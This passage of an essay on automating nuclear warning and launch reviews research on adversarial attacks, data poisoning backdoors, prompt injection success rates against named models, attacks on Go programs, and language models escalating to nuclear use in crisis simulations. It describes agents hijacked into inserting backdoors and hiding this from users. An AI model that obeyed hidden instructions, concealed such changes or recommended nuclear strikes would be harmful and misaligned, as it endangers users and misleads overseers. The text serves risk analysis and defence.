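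A second stream of information came from KGB officers abroad, in a programme usually called RYaN. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German files to show how it worked. A catalogue from the mid-1980s lists 292 possible signs of a coming attack, some as minor as activity in the White House parking lot. Others were based on what the Warsaw Pact itself would do before a war, such as slaughtering cattle in large numbers. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming signs even if they doubted them. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

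Analysts cannot calculate the probability of an attack from data gathered like this. To judge how strongly a full parking lot suggests an attack, they need to know how often the lot is full when no attack is coming, and officers ordered to report alarming things will not supply good figures on that. The files do not seem to include a ranking of the signs or the number of them that would amount to a warning.

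The evidence only partly supports combining the two stories into one about a computer that frightened the Kremlin with biased reports from its own spies. Selective reporting affected the officers' observations, but nothing public shows how much of it entered the 40,000 items in the power model. According to the files, there were plans to process the signs by computer, along with software problems that apparently nobody solved.

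Historians also disagree about how much RYaN mattered. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, Miles (2021) uses Soviet and East European sources to argue that RYaN was still a research project in late 1983 and never put Soviet nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. Unlike Barrett, Miles also rejects the view that Soviet leaders feared the Able Archer exercise was cover for an attack. Other analysts think the fear was real, but even they have found no sign that anyone connected VRYAN to military plans. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought RYaN was a waste of time. Soviet officials could decide how much weight to give the number 45, but a system set to launch automatically below 40 would have been five points from starting a war with a country that was not about to attack.

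### Is "brittle" still the right word?

A brittle system does well in familiar conditions but tends to fail abruptly in unfamiliar ones. The standard examples date from 2019 or earlier. Rautenbach cites a program that played Atari games well until researchers added one or two random pixels to the screen, and image classifiers that failed when researchers rotated the objects. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green judged the learned systems of that period "not sufficiently mature" for nuclear operations without human control. That judgment was reasonable then, but it is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

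Weather forecasting is a better test because severe storms are both rare and dangerous, and learned models now compete with the physics-based simulations that forecasters have relied on for decades. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best model, FGN, forecast a storm's position better than Europe's leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. The two AI models in that part of the test also had a larger advantage over the physics-based system near cyclones than over the world as a whole. If learned models were still brittle in unusual conditions, that advantage should have shrunk or vanished near the storms.

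The same models did worse on cyclone strength. They tended to underestimate the highest winds, while the physics-based system stayed within 10% of the reference data on average. Their uncertainty estimates were also still miscalibrated. The winds were likely too weak partly because the main training set, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, makes cyclones too weak. Developers had trained the two models further on better data, but the models' predicted winds stayed close to ERA5's.

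Storms beyond the training data are harder still to forecast. In 2025, Sun and colleagues published an experiment with an AI weather model whose training data left out the strongest cyclones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that this model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most violent class. This is the closest parallel to nuclear warning, where the training data contain many small events and none of the largest kind. Chalumeau and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, since their models had learned from decades of real cyclones.

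*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, measuring reliability separately from ability. One measure is consistency. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability p scores (2p − 1)², so one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The researchers also checked whether accuracy fell when they reworded the instructions or made a tool fail, and whether the agents' confidence matched their results. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more capable but only slightly more reliable. They most needed to improve at being consistent and predicting their own failures.

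These results date from February 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed. The tasks were also ordinary office and computing work. But a system that gives a different answer to the same radar data on a second run is not fit to make a launch decision.

All of these tests need someone who can tell whether the answers are correct. A cyclone forecast can be checked within days, but evaluators may never learn why another country has moved its missiles, and they then have to rely on a judge's opinion of the assessment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks or judge. It also notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which makes an average score a poor guide to the worst case.

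Good models now handle many unusual inputs that would have made earlier models fail, so "brittle" is out of date as a general description. But they can still be wrong about events more extreme than any in their training data, and their confidence is not a reliable sign of when this is happening.

### What progress can and cannot supply

Simulation is the optimists' answer to the shortage of missile data, and it is a good one. Missiles obey known physics, so engineers can calculate how a rocket's exhaust would look to a satellite, or how 500 warheads would look to a radar, and generate millions of variations. Weather researchers have simulated plausible storms that were never observed. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the recorded starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm turned west like Hurricane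 Sandy, which hit the American east coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Such storms could become training data.

This argument is probably right about perception. Better sensors, simulated attacks and larger models should keep reducing how often software mistakes sunlight for a rocket engine. But the ERA5 result is a warning that a model can inherit errors from its synthetic data and keep them through later training. Forecasters found the weak winds by comparing the models with real storms. *Generated storm lifecycles* likewise checked its model's output against 96 withheld extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, but nobody can check a simulated first strike this way.

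The people who write a simulation also have to guess how an enemy would attack, just as the programmers of a launcher would, because physics determines only how a missile flies. They may imagine an enemy much like themselves, as the KGB did.

The optimists also argue that a capable general model would not need examples of nuclear war. Its training data would include physics, military history and accounts of past false alarms, so it could reason about an event it had never seen. It might work out that a strange radar echo came from the Moon, or that nobody would start a war with five missiles. People also reason about events they have never experienced. Petrov had never faced a real nuclear attack, and neither has any officer on duty today, so a lack of examples does not by itself show that people judge better than machines.

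This is a strong reply to the claim that a machine could never recognise a new situation. Progress in reasoning may well remove that part of the objection, although the behaviour of language models in simulated crises raises separate doubts. A model could still reason sensibly from a false premise about what the enemy intends. To measure how often a model's reasoning about nuclear attacks is right, evaluators would need a set of real cases with known answers, which more computing power will not provide.

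Technical progress also cannot provide the chance to learn from mistakes. When people wait, they soon find out that an alarm was false, because no warheads arrive. After the Moon's echo set off a false alarm at Thule, engineers could fix the radar because nobody had launched missiles in response. An automatic launcher that acted on the echo would have revealed the same fault too late for anyone to fix it.

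*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) suggests borrowing a method from the regulation of nuclear power. States would agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year, and engineers would estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of each step leading to a launch. Suppose a model produces a false warning of attack once in 100 years, other systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000, and officers miss the error one time in 100. The risk is then one in 10 million a year. Removing the officers raises it to one in 100,000. The risk rises by the same amount if the officers stay but the model turns out to produce a false warning every year instead of once a century.

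The method usefully shows which number matters, but distribution shift makes that number very hard to obtain. States can slowly measure the rate of phantom attacks in peacetime, but they cannot measure the rate in the first hours of a war between nuclear powers, when they would most likely switch on a launcher. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even one in 10 million is too high.

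## How an adversary can deceive or corrupt an AI system

A warning system can err by accident, as when a radar in Greenland mistook the rising Moon for a missile attack, but an enemy can also look for events that the system gets wrong and produce them deliberately. If a classifier errs on one event in 1,000, its operators will see errors at about that rate when events arrive by chance. But an enemy who can find and reproduce one of those errors has no reason to present anything else, so the operators may see only errors from a system that still scores 99.9% on tests.

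### The worst case within a bound

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave what became the standard definition of an adversarial input. Take an input x, such as a photograph, with the correct label y, and a model with parameters θ. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ to the photograph, chosen to reach

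max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S

Here S is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as altering each pixel's brightness by at most 1%. The attacker picks the slight change to the photograph that makes the model most wrong.

An invented example shows why slight changes to a picture can have a large effect. A model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.1, the effects mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.1. If an attacker raises the pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and lowers those with negative weights by 0.1, the effects all add up, and the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. The attacker's changes are no larger per pixel than the noise, but they move the total a hundred times as far. Engineers who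 tested the model with random noise would almost certainly never come across the attacker's pattern.

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss on unaltered examples. Mądry and colleagues proposed adversarial training, which minimises the average worst-case loss. At each step, the training program alters the examples to make the model fail, then adjusts the model to get the altered versions right. Their best models kept 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried on handwritten digits, but only 46% on small colour photographs. Even a perfect result would cover only the small changes to an image that engineers had specified in advance, and nobody has a complete list of what a hostile state might do.

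### Inputs, training data and software

An adversary can deceive an AI system without altering it by giving it misleading inputs. Military decoys are an old example. Language models are usually misled through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document and the model follows them instead of its user's. An assistant that summarises foreign documents for an intelligence analyst could encounter such text. A radar classifier takes no written instructions, so an enemy can only mislead it about what is in the sky.

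Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to a particular trigger, in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was fairly harmless and stopped the model from giving useful output. Planting it took 250 poisoned documents at every model size, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, these made up 0.00016% of the training text. If attackers had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the text, larger training sets would have been safer.

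Outsiders would find missile-warning data much harder to poison than data from the open internet. But some of it comes from watching a rival's forces, and a rival that knows it is being watched could act to mislead. A backdoor is also hard to find once planted, because ordinary tests do not contain its trigger. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Experts cannot yet get comparable proof that a model is sound by measuring its parameters.

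Intrusion means altering the software itself, either by breaking into the network or by corrupting a component or update from a supplier. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, and so misjudge its chances.

Intruders can also attack through AI coding tools. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved agents that write and edit software. In one kind of attack, hidden text led an agent to insert a backdoor into a program it was supposed to debug. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message also gave the user no sign of it. A defence supplier whose programmers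 use such agents would have to check the code directly, because the agent's account of its work could be misleading.

An enemy can combine these routes. For instance, it could steal a copy of a model and then search for misleading inputs in private for as long as it liked.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a system can far outperform people on average and still fail badly in the worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker made only legal moves, and its designers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its internal parameters. After training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman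 settings.

Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

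People had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. More computing time during the game helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on an expensive home computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Each held up well against the original attack, but new attackers beat all of them.

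| Defence | Losses to the original or earlier attackers | Losses to newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the attack | None | Up to 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A few percent | 81% to 90% |
| Building a program on a different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attackers needed little computing power. One that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. Most of the attackers used variations on the same ring of stones. People found these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs had apparently not learned the general pattern.

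The defences were partly effective. The attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defended program searched eight times as many positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program to resist any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think training against enough attacks might eventually make a program fully robust. But finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

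How far the Go results apply to nuclear warning depends on how much an enemy can practice. The Go attackers played against their target as often as they wanted, which no state could do against another's warning system without being noticed. When Wang and colleagues used their program against two other superhuman Go programs without further training, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Secrecy therefore offers protection, though less than those figures suggest, because people who understood the trick used it to beat several other programs. Go is also easier to defend than nuclear warning, since its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

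### How often attacks on frontier models succeed

The measurements for language models are newer, and they vary widely with how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defences, the researchers measured success rates as low as 1% with a standard set of old attacks, but above 95% for both with adapted attacks.

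In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Because the contestants could see the whole conversation before attacking, the researchers regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But that bound depends on the attacker. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, and it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

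An attacker's persistence also affects whether prompt injection succeeds, as figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) show.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
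| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.1% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 43.9% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

An attacker who made 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 was 13 times as likely to succeed as one who made a single attempt, which had a 4.7% chance. If the attempts had been independent, each with that same chance, at least one in 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time. The real figure is lower, presumably because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others.

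The bottom row shows that defences are improving fast, though the two sources' tests were not identical. Schneier on Security calls prevention "impossible in the general case" but reports much progress in specific cases. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but that for some kinds of request one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

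*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports the cost of breaking AI models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards cost $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the group found no attack that worked reliably across a whole subject, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. That difference, though large for a criminal, is trivial for a government.

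These numbers are not directly comparable because the tests behind them differ. VentureBeat compares a 96.3% robustness score for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% success rate per attempt against Anthropic's browser agent before its safeguards engaged. The GPT-5.5 test used known attacks, while the Anthropic test used an attacker that adapted as it went. Success rates also depend on how the attack reaches the model. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol worked, compared with 3.77% when the instructions arrived in outside content. Across a wider range of models, including some older ones, *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6% for hidden instructions.

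Newer models have since replaced several of these, and none was a warning system, so the percentages don't show how likely one is to be fooled. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI. Nasr and colleagues found that a low success rate for known attacks is poor evidence about an attacker who has studied the defence, and this pattern seems the most likely to carry over.

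### A false attack or a hidden one

In the nuclear case, an enemy could make the system report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is.

A nuclear rival has little reason to fake its own attack, because the retaliation would fall on it. A third party might, if it wanted two nuclear powers to fight and expected to escape blame. Cold War strategists called a war started this way a catalytic war. Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced AI could make large-scale deception easier, including for third parties, at a time when leaders are already struggling with large amounts of machine-generated data.

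No third party is publicly known to have faked a nuclear attack to provoke a launch, and doing so would be very difficult. The third party would need detailed knowledge of a secret system and would have to produce consistent false readings across several kinds of sensor. It would then have to deceive people who can ask who gains from the warning. An automatic launcher would remove that human check. It would also make the plot more attractive, because a fixed trigger's response is easier to predict than a president's.

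A dead hand is harder to provoke with false data because it waits for nuclear explosions. But detecting an explosion does not establish who caused it. If a terrorist group set off a nuclear bomb in a capital during a crisis and killed the leadership, a system designed to treat an explosion and loss of contact with the leadership as an enemy attack would retaliate against a country that had not attacked.

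Hiding an attack is the more natural aim for a nuclear rival. A state planning a first strike would like the other side's warning to come late or not at all. If the other side relies on launch on warning, a ten-minute delay could mean losing its land-based missiles. If it relies on a dead hand, the rival would want to disable the system secretly, so that the other side still believed it had a working deterrent.

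A country with submarines at sea can retaliate even if it fails to detect an incoming attack, so launching on a false warning is a worse mistake than missing a real one. Deciding which mistake to risk is harder for a state whose whole nuclear force could be destroyed on the ground, and such a state also has the most reason to want automatic retaliation.

### Why guarding against one mistake invites the other

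Suppose warning software combines everything its sensors report into a single score. On days without an attack, the score follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. During an attack, the curve has the same shape but is centred on about 6. If the alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds 3.7, it will give a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and detect 99% of attacks, the same rates as in the earlier Bayes example.

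Now suppose an adversary can shift the score by 1, upwards to fake an attack or downwards to hide one.

| Alarm threshold | False alarm on an ordinary day | False alarm when someone fakes an attack | Ordinary attacks missed | Hidden attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (as designed) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300 | 1% | 9% |
| 4.7 (set against fakes) | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 37% |
| 2.7 (set against hiding) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 23 | 0.04% | 1% |

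No threshold restores both the original false-alarm rate and the original miss rate. Raising the threshold by 1 exactly cancels the effect of faking, but the system then misses more than a third of hidden attacks. Lowering it by 1 cancels the effect of hiding, but one faked attack in 23 then sets off the alarm.

Better technology can keep both false alarms and missed attacks rare. If engineers moved the two curves further apart, with attacks centred on 8 instead of 6, a threshold of 4.7 would keep false alarms at 1 in 10,000 and missed attacks at 1% against this particular adversary. But an adversary who learned to shift the score by 2 would bring the problem back.

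Having people check alarms eases the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, because the alarm threshold can be set low. If an alarm only alerts an officer, a false one wakes the officer and takes a few minutes to check. An automatic launcher has to use the same threshold to detect an attack and to retaliate.

Deception also makes alarms less reliable. In the earlier crisis example, with a 1% chance of attack each day, an alarm was right about 99% of the time. If there is also a 1 in 200 chance each day that a third party successfully fakes an attack, that figure drops to about 66%. Engineers can estimate a chip's failure rate from past records, but they cannot estimate the chance of a faked attack that way because it depends on what somebody decides to do. Years without a faked attack may only mean that nobody has yet had a reason to try.

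### What the defences can do

The usual first defense is to isolate the system from other networks. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop suggested this mainly to keep AI agents from spreading into other systems, but it would also shut out most remote intruders and any hostile text on the internet. An isolated system can still be attacked, because warning software has to receive signals from outside and people have to bring in training data and install updates. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control network had no internet connection.

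Using several types of sensor is a stronger defence. An adversary who can fool one type may be unable to fool another, and producing matching false reports from both is harder still, which is a good reason to keep the dual phenomenology rule. But the rule depends on the sensors failing independently, and a deliberate attacker would try to make both fail at once or would attack the software that combines their reports, where a single intrusion could falsify both. If a learned model reads both sensors, a backdoor in that model could also affect both reports.

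Adversarial training makes attacks harder, as the Go and language-model results show, and any learned system used for warning should have it. For a launch system, though, the defender has to train against an attack before an adversary uses it. KataGo's developer could add each new attack to the training data after seeing it win, and AI companies do much the same with new prompt injections. The owner of an automatic launcher might not discover a new attack until it had caused a launch.

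Supporters of automation can fairly reply that these problems are not unique to AI. Radar operators have faced jamming and decoys since the Second World War, and in 1944 the Allies persuaded German commanders that the main landing in France would come at Calais. Officers can also be bribed, frightened or lied to. A machine cannot be blackmailed, and it may detect inconsistencies in the data that a tired person would miss.

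People can be deceived too, but an attacker with a copy of a model can secretly try millions of inputs against it, and whatever works on the copy will usually work on every identical system in service. Nobody can rehearse this way on a particular officer, and two officers will not necessarily fall for the same trick. A suspicious officer can also telephone someone. These advantages shrink if all the officers rely on the same software. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments. Williams wants independent safety reviews of nuclear systems to stop assuming that the technology behaves as designed.

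Rautenbach recommends giving leaders more time, either by giving up launch on warning or by taking silo-based missiles off alert. Rautenbach proposed this because of the technical flaws of machine learning, but waiting exposes a faked attack as well as an accidental false alarm.

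## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Even a perfect warning system would only detect incoming missiles, and someone would still have to choose a response. Researchers have tested how language models make such choices by having them play national leaders in simulated crises. The results are relevant to using models to advise leaders, and to the hope that a capable general-purpose model could reason through a nuclear crisis without having seen one.

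### How a simulation runs

A program sends the model a text describing the country it plays, its rivals, events so far and the moves it can make. The model writes out its reasoning and picks a move. The program works out the consequences, adds them to the text and sends it back for the next turn. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different games, and researchers run each scenario several times. They then rate the moves on an escalation scale. The idea comes from the strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 described the path to all-out nuclear war as a ladder with 44 rungs.

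Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the first well-known study of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had eight copies of a model each run a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. They tested five models this way, running ten games per model from each of three starting points: a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack.

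The researchers graded moves by severity from 1 to 6 and gave grade x a score of 2ˣ − 4. De-escalation scores −2, a status-quo move 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's daily score is the sum of its moves' scores. The table shows the results from the neutral start.

| Model | Violent non-nuclear moves | Nuclear moves | Nuclear moves per game | Average score |
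|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-3.5's nations made more than one nuclear move in an average fortnight. These were only 0.21% of their moves, but the nations made hundreds of moves per game. The average score is more misleading than this percentage because it adds up moves. GPT-4 made many moves, none of them violent, and scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which sometimes used nuclear weapons.

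GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made no nuclear moves from any starting point. But GPT-4's score, like GPT-3.5's, sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted the jumps.

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before the training on human feedback that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a simulated nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." No company would deploy such a model as an adviser, but the difference in behavior between the two versions suggests that restraint depends heavily on that training, which people can partly undo.

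### Models beside human experts

Rivera and colleagues did not compare their models with human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, each team sets rules of engagement, including rules for a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team must plan a response. Players could choose from 21 actions across the two moves, none of them nuclear.

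For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. This is a lenient standard of agreement with only 48 human teams. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets.

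Human teams escalated too. Those that had made a de-escalatory choice in the first move still had a 65% chance of making an aggressive one in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so GPT-4 may not have differed from people.

The models were much worse at simulating disagreement. Each model had to write a discussion among a team of six players, who mostly gave short statements and agreed with each other. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's choices. A leader who asked such a model for a range of advisers' views would probably get the same view from each adviser.

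### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. The two fictional powers loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a small army. State Beta has 347 warheads, 140 divisions and a leader known for dramatic gestures.

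Each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides act at the same time. They choose from 30 options, which Payne numbered from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received only descriptions of the options, not the numbers. The side that escalates further generally gains territory, and a lead of five points wins. Any action at 125 or above carries a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushes it one to three steps higher.

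| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are out of the 14 times each model played a side. At least one side reached 450 in 95% of games, which became the headline figure. This may slightly overstate nuclear use, because options 850 and 950 count as crossing 450 but are threats against cities, not attacks.

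Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases occurred when the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 in one game and 725 in another to 1,000. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that both games ended immediately, so there was no chance to see how the model would react to its own accident. Claude never reached strategic nuclear war in 14 games, but so small a sample is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%.

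Payne's program produced accidents at random, and they occurred in 86% of games. In the news report *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs wrongly attributed them to the models taking actions that went beyond their own reasoning.

GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. In games without one, it typically peaked at 175, which means moving tactical weapons forward, reached 450 in only 17% of games and won none. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it typically peaked at 900, reached 450 every time and won 75%. Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one, partly because it predicted GPT-5.2's next moves from its earlier restraint. Payne concedes that the deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

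Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action and 18% of the time after an action at 450 or above. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

### The same model under other rules

The nearest thing to a replication of Payne's study gave a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The models described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, and set their own goals. The two sides avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again backed away. When they then told Red to settle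 the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times. The game also differed from Payne's in both its free-form moves and its lack of assigned goals, and League and Dawson say they do not know which mattered.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduces the decision to one move. The model advises a country that has already armed its nuclear weapons against a rival that has none. Launching guarantees victory without retaliation, and the instructions mention neither civilians nor ethics. Nine models answered 30 times in each of four languages, in versions where the country they advised was losing, level or well ahead.

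GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version. Claude Opus 4.6, answering in English, never launched when level or ahead but launched in 90% of runs when losing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt that told Sonnet which language to reason in but had no strategic content. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, up from 40% without the instruction, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

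The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. They chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use in under 2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

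GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the test matters.

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2, as the researchers counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | 12 to 20 turns against another model | 100% of games |
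| Touchent | One move, where launching wins and nobody can retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

Part of the spread arises because some rates are per game and others are per answer. A 2% chance of nuclear use per move would mean nuclear use in about 26% of 15-turn games. That still leaves a very wide gap. DeepSeek V3.2 shows a similar gap, with nuclear use in under 2% of answers in the benchmark and in at least 83% of Touchent's runs.

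Models also give different answers when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues found that models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often.

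The models' choices depended more on which country they acted for than on the wording of the prompt. They picked a nuclear option in 31% of answers when acting for North Korea and 10% when acting for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, because the answers sometimes cited a state's actual policies, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences to the prompt that warned the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but had no significant effect on most of the other models.

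### Objections to the games

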